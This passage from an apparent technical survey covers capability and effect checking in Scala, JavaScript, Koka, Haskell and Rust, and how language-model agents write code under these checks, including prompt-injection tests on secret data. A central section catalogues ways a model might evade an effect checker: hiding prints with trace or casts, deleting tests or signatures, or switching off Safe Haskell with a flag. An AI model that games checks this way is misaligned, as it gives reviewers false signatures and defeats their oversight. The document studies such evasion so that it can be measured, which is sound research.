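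The compiler infers each closure's capture set, so a programmer who calls `sumPrices` doesn't have to write one. The logging closure is also allowed in most other places, including the standard `lines.map`, which takes a function with the ordinary arrow. The new rule therefore affects a model's code only where a signature requires a pure function, or where the code would keep a capability for longer than its permission lasts.

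Changing an outside variable can also break the rule. *Introduction to Scala 3's Capture Checking and Separation Checking*, a blog post by the developer tanishiking, describes a `map` that accepts only pure functions and rejects a closure that adds each element to an outside variable. Many programmers write sums this way, and nearly all of GPT-5's Scala programs in FPEval contained some imperative code, so a model could easily make this mistake in code that has to be pure.

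### What safe mode forbids

Capture checking alone leaves escape hatches open. A programmer could cast a `String ->{log} Int` to a `String -> Int`, and the compiler would forget about the file. *Safe mode* closes these hatches. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, a programmer turns it on with a compiler option or with the line `import language.experimental.safe`. It imposes six restrictions:

1. The program may not contain unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
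2. It may not use the module `caps.unsafe`, which contains ways around capture checking.
3. It may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which silence compiler checks.
4. It may not use runtime reflection, which lets a program look up classes and methods by name while it runs.
5. Capture checking is always on, including for changes to mutable data.
6. The program may use a global object only if that object is itself safe.

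The sixth restriction probably affects ordinary code the most. Safe mode permits most of the basic `scala` package, strings and number classes, but not the global print functions or Java's file classes, which many Scala programs use. So a model that ends its program with `println(total)`, as models often do, gets a compile error unless a library supplies its own `println`.

Code can still throw exceptions, although it can leak information through them. Scala's designers considered it too cumbersome to require a capability for every possible division by zero. Instead, callers of untrusted code can wrap the call in `Try`, which turns an exception into an ordinary value.

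Libraries still need some unsafe features, so programmers can mark a library that uses them `@assumeSafe` after checking it. Scala's documentation gives the example of an email function that asks the user to confirm before sending anything. A model's code can call this function but not the underlying mail system. Safe mode thus limits unsafe features to libraries that a person is responsible for.

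### TACIT: acting by writing Scala

Most agents act through *tool calls*. The model names a tool and its arguments in JSON, and the agent program runs the tool. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the model writes short Scala programs instead. Odersky designed Scala, and his group at EPFL develops capture checking, so they are testing their own technology.

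TACIT is a server that existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to. The agent sends it a snippet of Scala, which the compiler checks. If the snippet compiles, TACIT runs it in a session that can keep variables from earlier snippets. If not, the agent receives the error message and can try again.

Snippets can reach the outside world only through a library. The function `requestFileSystem` opens one directory, `requestExecPermission` allows a list of commands, and `requestNetwork` allows a list of hosts. Each permission lasts for one block of code:

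```scala
val lines = requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  access("/shop/prices.txt").readLines()
}
```

Scala passes the file-system capability to `access` implicitly, so this snippet contains no capture set and looks like ordinary Scala. Without `.readLines()`, the block would return the file handle itself, and the compiler would reject it because the handle would outlive the permission.

Odersky and colleagues' version of safe mode also requires *explicit nulls*, a setting in which the compiler gives a value that might be `null` a different type from one that cannot be. An early version of the software only approximated safe mode. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the group's GitHub page for the project, a separate program searched each snippet for forbidden patterns, and the group planned to move to the official safe mode. The official mode might reject a somewhat different set of snippets.

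### Typed Scala compared with tool calls

Odersky and colleagues tested whether writing Scala makes an agent perform worse on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company policy and changes bookings or orders. In one version the agent made ordinary tool calls. In the other its only tool ran Scala code, with a library that had one Scala function for each of the original tools. Each of three open models attempted every task ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the percentage of Scala snippets that needed at least one retry because they did not compile.

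| | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala | Retries, airline | Retries, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 7.93 | 1.57 |

Scala scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The smallest leads mean little on their own. With DeepSeek, Scala's 0.8-point lead on the airline tasks is four conversations out of 500 (50 tasks, ten runs each). But if using Scala really lowered scores by several points, it would be unlikely to lead in all six comparisons.

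Retries added few extra snippets. When a snippet failed to compile, the agent needed between 1.06 and 1.39 further attempts on average. In the worst case, DeepSeek's airline runs, this added 0.0793 × 1.39 ≈ 0.11 snippets for each original one. In gpt-oss-120b's retail runs, it added about 0.004. The compiler takes less than a second per snippet, so the model accounts for nearly all of the extra time.

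Odersky and colleagues ran a second benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, only with MiniMax M2.5. It consists of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent fixed 43.3 percent of the bugs with its usual tools and 41.7 percent when it had to do everything through Scala, a difference of five bugs that could easily be due to chance. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents rely on shell commands for such work, and that these are harder to express through their library.

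### The errors that agents made

The paper's appendix lists two compile errors that recurred in the customer service tasks. The first comes from explicit nulls. Agents wrote code of this form, in which a failed lookup produces `null`:

```scala
val prices = ids.map { id =>
  try { getPrice(id) } catch { case e: Exception => null }
}
prices.filter(p => p != null && p.onSale)
```

This is a common habit in Java and older Scala code. In the appendix, the compiler rejects a filter like the one in the last line, even though the code checks for `null` before using the value. Scala code typically solves this by returning an `Option`, which is either `Some(price)` or `None`.

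But the compiler's error message suggests two ways around the null check. One is to add `.nn`, which asserts that the value isn't null. The other is to import `scala.language.unsafeNulls`, which relaxes the check. Odersky and colleagues don't report which repairs the agents chose.

The other recurring error is failing to escape the dollar sign. In a Scala string that begins with `s"`, a dollar sign introduces a variable, so `s"The fee is $50"` does not compile and the agent has to write `$$50`. Agents that discuss refunds often make this mistake. It is unrelated to capabilities and could also occur in ordinary Scala.

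### Does "no significant loss" hold?

Benchmarks by Odersky and colleagues support the claim that the tested models can use a supplied Scala library about as well as they can make tool calls. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that agents can generate capability-safe code "with no significant loss in task performance".

Tool calls are a weak baseline for comparing languages. A model that writes code can loop over ten orders in one snippet, while a model that makes tool calls usually needs a separate call for each. Python would offer the same advantage. Measuring how much performance an agent loses by writing Scala would require a third version that writes Python against the same library, which the paper doesn't include.

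Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to Scala's typed results and the compiler's feedback, but the details don't fit this well. Functions in the airline prompt return typed objects such as `Reservation`, while nearly all of those in the retail prompt that the paper prints return plain strings. Yet gpt-oss-120b made its largest gain in retail. All three models also needed four to five times as many retries in the airline tasks as in the retail tasks, perhaps because typed objects give a model more chances to make type errors. A simpler explanation for the gains is that code of any kind suits these tasks.

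The customer service tasks also required little capture checking. The functions in the prompts have signatures such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation`, with no capture sets and no parameters that must be pure. A snippet that looks up a reservation, checks its status and cancels it would look the same in Scala with or without capabilities. The prompts listed every type and function the agent needed and prohibited importing libraries. Under these conditions, the low retry rates show that models can write short, plain Scala.

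Performance is much better on such snippets than on whole programs. On Multi-LCB's competition puzzles, gpt-oss-120b scored 17 points lower in Scala than in Python. In TACIT, fewer than 2 percent of the same model's snippets failed to compile, but the model only had to call a library that already contained the difficult part of each program.

SWE-bench Lite required the agent to use more of the capability library, because it had to request access to files and commands. But the bugs are in Python projects, so the fixes are in Python. The agent used Scala to search the project and write Python text into files.

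### Where the capture rules mattered

Odersky and colleagues' experiments with secret data better test whether models can write useful code under capture rules. A protected directory holds files such as API keys and an incident report. Reading one returns a `Classified[String]`, which wraps the text. Its `map` method accepts only pure functions, so the agent's code can transform the text but not print it, save it to an ordinary file or send it anywhere. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose answer is also wrapped.

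Some of the 12 tasks were routine, such as listing the endpoints in a README, and others involved secrets, such as anonymising employee reviews. Each task ran with ten different *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in text the agent reads), making 120 trials per model. With secrets wrapped, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 119 trials correctly (99.2 percent), MiniMax M2.5 completed 108 (90.0 percent), and neither leaked any secrets.

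Without the wrapper, Sonnet completed only 83.3 percent and MiniMax 88.3 percent. These results don't show that capture rules improve a model's code, because Odersky and colleagues report that Sonnet often exceeded its turn or time limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The trials are also less varied than their number suggests, because they repeat the same 12 tasks ten times.

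Unlike the compile errors from customer service, those from these experiments involve capabilities. Some agents called `println` or wrote to a file inside `Classified.map`. Another tried to return a list of file handles from a `requestFileSystem` block. In each case the compiler blocked something the rules exist to prevent, even if the agent only wanted to look at its data.

One error was different. An agent defined a helper function that prints the first few lines of a file, and gave the parameter the wrong type:

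```scala
def describeFile(entry: FileEntry): Unit    // no open file fits this type
def describeFile(entry: FileEntry^): Unit   // accepts an open file
```

The helper did nothing forbidden, but the compiler rejected the call because a plain `FileEntry` is a pure type and any handle from `access` carries the file-system capability. Adding `^` to the type fixes the error by indicating that the value may hold capabilities. Ordinary Scala has no such notation, so a model has to remember it when writing its own helper functions for files. Snippets that only call library functions avoid the issue, but larger programs would run into it often.

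The paper reports retry rates only for the customer service tasks, so it is unclear how many attempts Sonnet needed to reach its 99.2 percent.

### A comparison with restricted Python

The closest thing to a Python baseline comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, chat and travel tasks while some of the text they read contains prompt injections. Odersky and colleagues compare TACIT with published results for CaMeL, an earlier system in which the model writes restricted Python and can't define its own functions. The figures are percentages of user tasks completed.

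| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Workspace | 53.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 | 52.9 |
| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable, which is generous to TACIT in the case of OpenAI's o4-mini. That model did worse with TACIT in all four areas, by more than 20 points in two of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with TACIT in banking and travel, and it almost completely failed in travel with CaMeL.

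These differences can't be attributed to the language alone. CaMeL divides the work between a planning model and a separate model that reads untrusted text, while TACIT uses one agent in an ordinary loop. TACIT also wrapped emails, chat messages and files as classified data, so the agent had to write code to handle text it could not see.

The prompt for these tests warns about several traps, some of which the compiler can't catch. If a closure inside `map` throws an exception, TACIT hides the exception because it might reveal secret data. The code appears to succeed, and the user receives an empty answer. Python programmers often use exceptions for missing data, so a model with this habit could fail without seeing an error. Odersky and colleagues told the agents to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead of throwing an exception.

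### A follow-up in which Scala lost

The same group's later *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a programmer write a call such as `agent[Int]("add up the prices")` in the middle of a Scala program. When the program reaches this call, a model writes code to take its place. The compiler checks that code against the surrounding program, including the requirement that the result be an `Int`, and the code runs only if it passes. It can contain further `agent` calls.

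Zhao and colleagues also used τ²-bench, with four domains and 392 tasks, but ran each task only once. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Scala | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
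| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| All tasks | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

With DeepSeek, the Scala version solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, 14 points less than the tool-calling agent. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", but the gap is far too large to be chance. The tool-calling agent's score may be slightly too high, because 75.5 percent of the 50 airline tasks would be 37.75 tasks, which is not a whole number. Its percentages would fit a total of 380 tasks, so 12 runs may be missing. Even if all 12 were failures, the tool-calling agent would have solved 87 percent, 11 points more than the Scala version.

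The compiler also rejected far more code than in TACIT. In the retail domain, 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's snippets failed to compile, which meant about seven rewrites per task. Gemini's failure rate ranged from 3.2 percent in retail to 89 percent in telecom. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the compiler rejected so much code partly because models have seen less Scala than Python. That may raise the overall error rate, but it can't explain Gemini's gap between domains, since the language is the same. The telecom tasks must have required code that was harder for Gemini to get right.

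LACUNA's basic design needs only ordinary Scala types, and capture checking is an optional layer. So most of the rejected snippets probably failed for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong argument type or a missing name.

Several differences might explain why Scala agents did slightly better than tool-calling agents in TACIT but clearly worse in LACUNA. The models were different, and Zhao and colleagues switched off reasoning for both kinds of agent. In TACIT, an agent could answer the customer in plain text and wrote code only when it needed a tool. In LACUNA, every customer message triggers an `agent` call, so the model must combine tool results, earlier turns and policy rules in code. Type errors can interrupt an agent more often when more of its work passes through typed code.

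LACUNA did better on AgentDojo, where Zhao and colleagues gave each agent only the capabilities its task required. It completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons. With o4-mini, for example, LACUNA completed 66.0 percent of banking tasks and TACIT completed 59.0 percent. On workspace tasks with the same model, LACUNA completed 55.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for CaMeL's restricted Python.

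On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of DeepSeek's snippets, and two thirds of the questions needed no retry. DeepSeek answered 27.1 percent correctly. Zhao and colleagues say type checking did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark, but they did not run an agent without type checking on it.

Checking a whole snippet before running it has a practical benefit that these scores don't measure. Suppose a model writes one line that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and a second line with a type error. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100 and the model can retry from the same state. Without this check, the subtraction would already have happened when the second line failed, and rerunning both lines would subtract the money twice.

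### Hardened JavaScript

JavaScript programs normally have a great deal of *ambient access*, meaning any code can use powerful features without anyone passing them in. In a browser, any function can call `fetch` to contact a server. Built-in objects are also mutable, so a program can change how every list behaves by adding or replacing a method. Conffab's conference talk *Hardened JavaScript* explains that this benefits websites because small programs called shims can add new features to old browsers. But a malicious package can also change a built-in function that the rest of the program relies on.

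Hardened JavaScript removes both. Endo, an open-source project that maintains an implementation, describes three additions to the language:

- `lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, such as the prototype from which every list gets its methods.
- `harden` freezes an object that a programmer wants to share, so that code that receives it can use but not alter it.
- `Compartment` creates a separate environment for running code.

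The documentation of the software, which Socket reproduces, states that a compartment has only the capabilities that a program expressly gives it.

Here is an ordinary JavaScript version of the price list task. It gives every list a `sum` method, then downloads the file and adds up the lines:

```js
Array.prototype.sum = function () {
  return this.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0);
};

async function total(url) {
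  const response = await fetch(url);
  const text = await response.text();
  return text.trim().split("\n").map(Number).sum();
}
```

In a compartment after `lockdown`, this code fails at the first statement, because `Array.prototype` is frozen and nobody can add a method to it. A model that fixes only this would get a second error when it calls `total`, since the compartment has no `fetch`. The repair is to write `sum` as a separate function and to accept the means of reading the prices as an argument:

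```js
const sum = (numbers) => numbers.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0);

async function total(readPrices) {
  const text = await readPrices();
  return sum(text.trim().split("\n").map(Number));
}
```

The program that creates the compartment decides what `readPrices` does:

```js
const readPrices = harden(async () => {
  const response = await fetch("/prices.txt");
  return response.text();
});
const guest = new Compartment({ readPrices });
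```

Code in the compartment can now read only this one file from the network. The repaired `total` is ordinary JavaScript that runs anywhere, with no new notation like Scala's `^`. Programmers often pass functions as arguments to make code easier to test, so models have been trained on many examples of this style and only have to use it instead of the more common one.

The model gets less help in JavaScript than in Scala. No compiler reports both problems at once, and a forbidden call in a rarely used branch may go unnoticed until a customer triggers it. The error also doesn't undo anything the code has already done.

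### Practitioners' reports on restricted JavaScript

According to Endo's *ses shim*, Agoric, which runs smart contracts written in JavaScript, and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, both use hardened JavaScript in production to isolate contracts or plugins written by other developers, so people can write useful software under its rules. The evidence on language models consists of reports from people who build such systems, and none of the reports below includes a success rate.

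The most relevant paper is *DADL* (2026), which is about describing a company's tools to agents. In its "Code Mode", the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools through an object named `api`. The program runs in a sandbox that blocks all other access to the outside world, prevents it from running code from a string, and limits its running time and number of tool calls. One example fetches a project's open bug reports, keeps those that nobody is working on, and returns their numbers, titles and links. The paper states that current frontier models "handle this routinely", but this is an impression from experience, not a measurement. The example also processes the list using only `filter` and `map`, so it doesn't need any forbidden feature.

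A developer on DEV Community reports a similar experience with his own system, Contenox. He told a model to write JavaScript without `async` or `await`, using only a few supplied functions, and was surprised when the script worked immediately. This is a single anecdote, and his restrictions differ from those of hardened JavaScript.

Others have built or planned tools without publishing results. Socket's *enclave-vm* describes a package that runs AgentScript, a restricted JavaScript made for code from language models. The package checks and transforms each program before running it. Within the Endo project, kriskowal's *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* proposes an agent whose code would become requests shown to the user before anything runs.

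To measure how often models succeed, researchers could take JavaScript programs that models have already written for existing benchmarks, run them in a locked-down compartment, and count those that passed before and now fail. Solutions to programming puzzles would probably need almost no changes, because they rarely use the network or alter built-in objects. A web server or browser extension relies on ambient access in many places, so a model would have to plan from the start which functions receive which capabilities.

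## What counts as satisfying an effect checker honestly

A program can get past an effect checker in several ways, and some of them leave behind a signature that nobody should trust. Anyone who wants to count how often models cheat has to sort these ways first. The differences are easiest to see when a request conflicts with a type. Suppose a shop has this Haskell function, which multiplies a price in cents by a quantity:

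```haskell
price :: Int -> Int -> Int
price cents quantity = cents * quantity
```

The function's type has no `IO`, so the function is pure. If the shop's owner asks a model to log each call and the model only adds a print statement, the program no longer compiles.

### Six ways to add the log

The model can keep the function pure and return the log entry as data:

```haskell
price :: Int -> Int -> (Int, String)
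price cents quantity =
  (cents * quantity, "price " ++ show cents ++ " x " ++ show quantity)
```

The caller gets a pair and prints the second half. Passing these log entries around by hand is tedious in longer programs, so Haskell has a type called `Writer` that collects them alongside the result, as Hackage's *Control.Monad.Trans.Writer.Lazy* describes. But according to the blog post *Writer monad*, `Writer` is a poor choice for ordinary logging because the whole log stays in memory. A crash before the caller prints anything would also lose every entry.

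Another option is to change the signature openly, to `Int -> Int -> IO Int`. Callers that use the price then usually need `IO` in their own types too. In Koka the change can be narrower, with a custom effect such as `emit`, an example from Leijen that fits the shop well:

```koka
effect fun emit( msg : string ) : ()

fun price( cents : int, quantity : int ) : emit int
  emit("price " ++ cents.show ++ " x " ++ quantity.show)
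  cents * quantity
```

The signature shows that `price` sends messages and has no other effects. A handler elsewhere determines whether they go to the console, a file or a list that a test can inspect.

The model could also give `price`, and every other function in the program, the broadest effect, which in Koka is `io`. In the current *std/core*, `io` includes the console, the network, the file system and the graphics system as well as the four effects of the 2012 definition. The compiler accepts this because a function may do less than its effect row permits. If somebody later adds a line to `price` that uploads the customer's order, the version with `io` still compiles, but the version with `emit` does not.

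Logging can fail, for instance when the disk is full, so a function that writes to a log file may also have the exception effect `exn`. The model can remove it by handling the exception and throwing the error away. Koka's original function for this had the following type, in Microsoft's 2013 paper on the language (simplified here):

```koka
catch : (() -> <exn|e> a, exception -> e a) -> e a
```

Like Flix's `FileRead` handler, `catch` removes the effect it handles, leaving only the action's other effects, written `e`. If the second argument, the exception handler, does nothing, the shop silently loses log entries, much like the discarded error in the Flix trial. The slides *Monadic User-Defined Effects in Koka* do the same with a calculation, where one function divides 42 by zero and a wrapper that returns 0 on any error has a type without `exn`. If `price` worked this way, customers would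 get goods for free whenever the calculation failed.

The quickest option in Haskell is an escape hatch:

```haskell
import Debug.Trace (trace)

price :: Int -> Int -> Int
price cents quantity =
  trace ("price " ++ show cents ++ " x " ++ show quantity) (cents * quantity)
```

`trace` prints its first argument and returns its second. Its type looks pure, and according to Hackage's *Debug.Trace* it doesn't belong in production code. A pricing function that logs sales with `trace` returns the right price, but its log may be wrong. If two customers each buy three items at 250 cents, the compiler may treat the two calls as the same pure expression, compute 750 once and print one line for two sales. `trace` is built on `unsafePerformIO`, whose effects may be merged, repeated or performed in an unpredictable order, according to Hackage's *GHC.IO.Unsafe*.

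The same trick fails in Flix. *Effect Systems vs Print Debugging*, by the language's developers, describes using `unchecked_cast` to hide the effect of a print statement. The compiler first rejects the call as a useless expression, because it is typed as having no effect and nothing uses its result. Assigning the result to an unused variable makes the program compile, but it prints nothing because the optimiser has deleted the line. Flix also uses effect types to decide which code it can run in parallel, so a false effect type can do more damage than a missing message.

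Finally, the model can alter the requirement or delete the check. It could log only the first call, remove a test that expects `price` to be pure, or delete the signature and leave only an inferred type, which limits nothing. Changing the build settings is less visible. Haskell's main compiler, GHC, has a mode called Safe Haskell that bans `unsafePerformIO` and similar loopholes. According to GHC's *Safe Haskell*, a single flag switches off the mode's checks for a module.

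### Where the line falls

All six responses can compile, so the compiler's verdict can't separate the honest ones from the others.

| Response | Is the signature true? | Where can a reviewer see it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return log entries as data | Yes | Signature | Honest |
| Admit the effect openly | Yes | Signature | Honest, unless the function had to stay pure |
| Give every function `io` | Yes, but it excludes almost nothing | Every signature | Honest but uninformative |
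| Handle the error and discard it | Yes | Function body only | Honest about effects, may hide failures |
| Use `trace` or a cast | No | Function body only | Evasion |
| Delete the check or change the task | Accurate at best, but no longer a limit | The list of changes, sometimes only in a build file | Evasion |

Only the escape hatch misleads callers. Deleting the check is also an evasion, because the owner doesn't get what they asked for.

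This makes the open change to `IO` harder to judge than it looks. If the project's instructions say that pricing code must stay pure, a model that switches to `IO` has weakened the requirement, even if it did so openly. It should return the log entries as data or tell the owner that the two demands conflict. If the function merely happened to be pure, changing its type is a natural part of adding the log. A benchmark needs to specify which case it is testing.

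An over-broad signature is true but gives the reader little information about which effects a function has. It is a reasonable choice for one function that changes daily, but using such signatures across a whole program removes the reason for using an effect-typed language. In Koka, a researcher can measure the problem by deleting the annotations, letting the compiler infer the effects and comparing the two. For the logging version of `price`, the declared row would cover eight kinds of effect and the inferred row would have one. The comparison has some error, since Koka's check for endless loops is limited and can add `div` to a function that always finishes.

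When a handler discards an error, whether it is honest depends largely on whether the fallback value is a correct answer. A discount of 0 is right if the lookup fails because the customer has no discount, but a price of 0 is wrong if the price calculation fails. The types are the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the handler.

### Hard cases

Some programs need an escape hatch. Suppose the shop uses a C library to add up long price lists, and a model calls it from Rust:

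```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn sum_cents(prices: *const i32, len: usize) -> i64;
}

fn total(prices: &[i32]) -> i64 {
    // SAFETY: the pointer and the length come from the same slice
    unsafe { sum_cents(prices.as_ptr(), prices.len()) }
}
```

Rust's compiler can't check C code, so the model has to put the call in an `unsafe` block unless it rewrites the library. The call passes the list's true length, so the C function should not read past the end, and the block is correct if the library works as intended. A researcher who only searches for `unsafe` would count it as an evasion, much as FPEval's script counted harmless `let` bindings as imperative code.

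Suppose `price` is slow because it searches for the best combination of discounts, and the model adds a cache of earlier results. If the cache lasts only for one call, Koka needs no escape hatch, because its compiler removes the state effect from a function's type when no outside code can observe the changes. In Microsoft's example, a Fibonacci function updates two variables in a loop and still has the type `total`, Koka's name for no effects.

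A cache that survives between calls falls outside this rule. In Haskell, a programmer can hide one with `unsafePerformIO`, and a note in the base library's source code on Hackage discusses such a table of stored results. Even with a lock around the table, an optimisation could compute a result too early, so the library has to hide the result from that part of the compiler. If the cache works, the same arguments always give the same price, and the pure signature is true for practical purposes. But suppose the model stores results by unit price and forgets the quantity. Three items at 250 cents cost 750, and a later call for four items also returns 750. In the opposite order, both calls return 1,000. This is a bug rather than an evasion, but it makes the signature false because the result depends on the order of the calls.

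Sometimes a cast makes a signature more accurate. Koka's compiler adds `div`, the effect for functions that may not finish, to a recursive function unless it can show that each call works on a smaller piece of data. A loop that counts from 1 to 10 fails this test because the counter grows. The loops in Koka's standard library therefore wrap the counter in a function called `pretend-decreasing`. The counter doesn't actually decrease, but the loop must still stop because the distance to the end shrinks by one each time. The library also has a function, `unique`, that returns a new number on every call. It uses `unsafe-total` to hide a global counter, but its signature still declares `ndet`, the effect for unpredictable results, which is what matters to callers. Idris 2, another language that checks whether functions finish, has a similar function called `assert_total`, and its *Builtin* recommends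 putting it around the smallest possible expression.

The C call, the working cache and the counting loop each contain an escape hatch, so they are not honest solutions in the strict sense. But they aren't evasions either, because the programmer's claim to the compiler is true in practice and the language's rules offered no reasonable alternative. They could be called *justified escape hatches*, and a study should count them separately.

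A model that uses `trace` and says so, in a message such as "I used `trace`, so the type doesn't show the logging; change it to `IO` for production", deceives nobody who reads the message. But the signature is still false, and the next programmer will see the code without the message, so a comment above the function would help more. If the owner had ruled out escape hatches, admitting to one doesn't make it acceptable, although it does let the owner reject the change. Programmers can't rely on the compiler to point out a leftover `trace`. A request for such a warning, *Debugging functions should throw warnings*, has the lowest priority in GHC's issue tracker. Safe Haskell offers firmer protection because a module in safe mode can't import `Debug.Trace`, which Hackage labels "Unsafe" in version 4.19.2 of the base library.

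### Evasion or ignorance?

The same line of code can come from a model that has learned the rule and bypasses it or from one that never learned the proper idiom. A model trained on many Haskell tutorials that use `trace` may use it for ordinary logging. Examples help a model that hasn't learned the idiom, as they did in PyLang, but may do little for one that tends to take the shortcut anyway.

The simplest test is to repeat the request and add that `price` must be truly free of side effects. The prompt shouldn't mention `Writer` or pairs, because that would teach the model the idiom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses `trace` in 40 of 100 runs with the plain request and in 5 of 100 with the added instruction, and returns the entries as data in the rest. In about 35 of the first 100 runs, the model could have written the honest version but didn't without the added instruction.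 These should count as evasions because the pure signature was already an instruction to avoid side effects, but they are mild ones. The 5 runs that used `trace` despite the explicit instruction are more serious, if the model understood what it was doing.

To check that, the researcher can separately ask the model for a function that returns its log entries as data, with no conflict to resolve. A model that fails this task probably doesn't know the idiom. The order of an agent's attempts is also evidence of whether it understood the rule. An agent that first changes `price` to `IO`, gets type errors in ten other functions, and then restores the old signature and wraps the print in `unsafePerformIO` has evidently understood it. An agent that writes `trace` in its first draft may not have thought about the rule.

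A model's stated reasoning can sometimes show whether it evaded the checker or made a mistake. A model that writes "The type is pure, so I'll hide the print" is evading the checker, while one that writes "`trace` is the standard way to log in Haskell" is mistaken. Cases where the model doesn't explain its choice are harder to judge, because written reasoning can leave out what actually led to the answer.

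### Escape hatches as ordinary engineering

Many experienced programmers would object that this makes too much of escape hatches, which are a normal tool. Koka's own standard library uses them, and Hackage allows `trace` for monitoring as well as debugging. GHC's manual describes a culture of avoiding unsafe functions "unless absolutely necessary", which implies that they sometimes are necessary. Rewriting the types of twenty functions to add one temporary print statement while debugging is a waste of time.

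Flix's developers accepted this argument in part. They added a printing function, `dprintln`, with a special effect called `Debug`. If a function's body doesn't match its signature, the compiler checks it again with `Debug` added, and if that works, it accepts the function without changing its signature. The developers call this a lie and allow it only during development. In production mode, any use of `dprintln` is a compile error. In a Hacker News thread, degurechaff's *Effect Systems vs. Print Debugging*, one commenter criticized that limit because programmers sometimes have to debug production builds, for instance when a browser misbehaves in a way that is too slow to reproduce in a debug build.

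The objection is right about escape hatches that are justified or that somebody will later remove. It is weaker for a log that the shop relies on, because `trace` may merge or drop entries. It also depends on a person having vouched for the unsafe code. Safe Haskell's counterpart to Scala's `@assumeSafe` is `Trustworthy`, which a module's author uses to promise that other code can't misuse the unsafe functions inside. Terei's (2011) slides on the design give an example in which Don Stewart marks the ByteString library `Trustworthy` and a website's administrator then decides whether to trust the package.

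When an agent writes the escape hatch and nobody reads the code, nobody has made that promise. By default, GHC accepts a `Trustworthy` mark on any module, including one an agent just wrote. The `-fpackage-trust` option limits this to packages the user has chosen to trust. A team could turn it on, compile the agent's code in safe mode, and keep the necessary escape hatches in a separate package that a person has reviewed.

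## How often models use escape hatches in Rust, TypeScript and Haskell

A count of escape hatches is hard to interpret without knowing how much code it covers and how many a person or an ordinary tool would have used for the same job. The most useful counts come from Rust, where the main escape hatch is a keyword, `unsafe`, that a script can find. Many researchers use models to translate C programs into Rust and often compare the results with C2Rust, a rule-based translator. C2Rust keeps C's pointers and mutable global variables, which Rust code can use only inside `unsafe`, so nearly all the code it writes is unsafe.

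### Do compiler errors lead to `unsafe`?

One plausible theory is that models write `unsafe` when they can't satisfy the compiler. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, assert that this happens frequently when the borrow checker rejects a model's code. Their example is a loop that collects lines of text, much like this one:

```rust
let mut names: Vec<&str> = Vec::new();
for _ in 0..n {
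    let mut line = String::new();
    io::stdin().read_line(&mut line).unwrap();
    names.push(line.trim()); // error: `line` does not live long enough
}
```

The list holds references to text that `line` owns, and Rust frees `line` at the end of each pass through the loop. A proper fix is to make the list a `Vec<String>`, which owns its text, and add `line.trim().to_string()` to it. According to Liu and colleagues, models instead wrap the code in `unsafe` or call `Box::leak`, which keeps the references valid by never freeing the lines. `Box::leak` is safe Rust, so a search for `unsafe` would not find it.

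Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this theory. The study they cite for it found that `unsafe` is widespread in existing Rust projects, which is evidence about the training text, not about how models respond to errors. They had GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, translate 104 LeetCode solutions from C into Rust. With a single attempt, 1.05 percent of its files contained an `unsafe` block. With their system AdaTrans, which gives the model compiler errors, failed tests and advice on repairing each kind of error for up to 20 rounds, the rate was 1.19 percent, or one file in each of three runs. C2Rust used `unsafe` in every file and for 98 percent of its lines.

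The rate of `unsafe` is practically the same after several rounds of compiler errors as after a single attempt, which is some evidence that the errors don't push the model towards `unsafe`. This isn't a clean test, because the repair advice steers the model towards safe code. Liu and colleagues also ran a version that returned compiler errors without the advice, but they report only how many of its programs compiled and passed. They credit the advice for the low rate of `unsafe`, although the model did equally well without it. The AdaTrans rate also covers only the 82 to 88 programs per run that passed all tests, so it misses any `unsafe` in the failed programs.

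The one unsafe file per run came from lookup tables that the C solution kept in global variables. The model copied them as `static mut`, a kind of global variable that Rust code can use only inside `unsafe`. On another problem, which Liu and colleagues traced step by step, the model did the same in its first draft, before the compiler had rejected anything.

### Longer programs

Puzzle solutions are short and rarely need pointers. In *LLM4C2Rust*, Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026) used harder material: seven command-line tools from GNU Coreutils, including `cat`, `head` and `tail`, with 6,544 lines of C in total. They had a model translate each program in segments and let it use `unsafe` where necessary. They then told the model to make the code safer and gave it passages from Rust's documentation. The table gives the total number of lines inside `unsafe` code across all seven programs.

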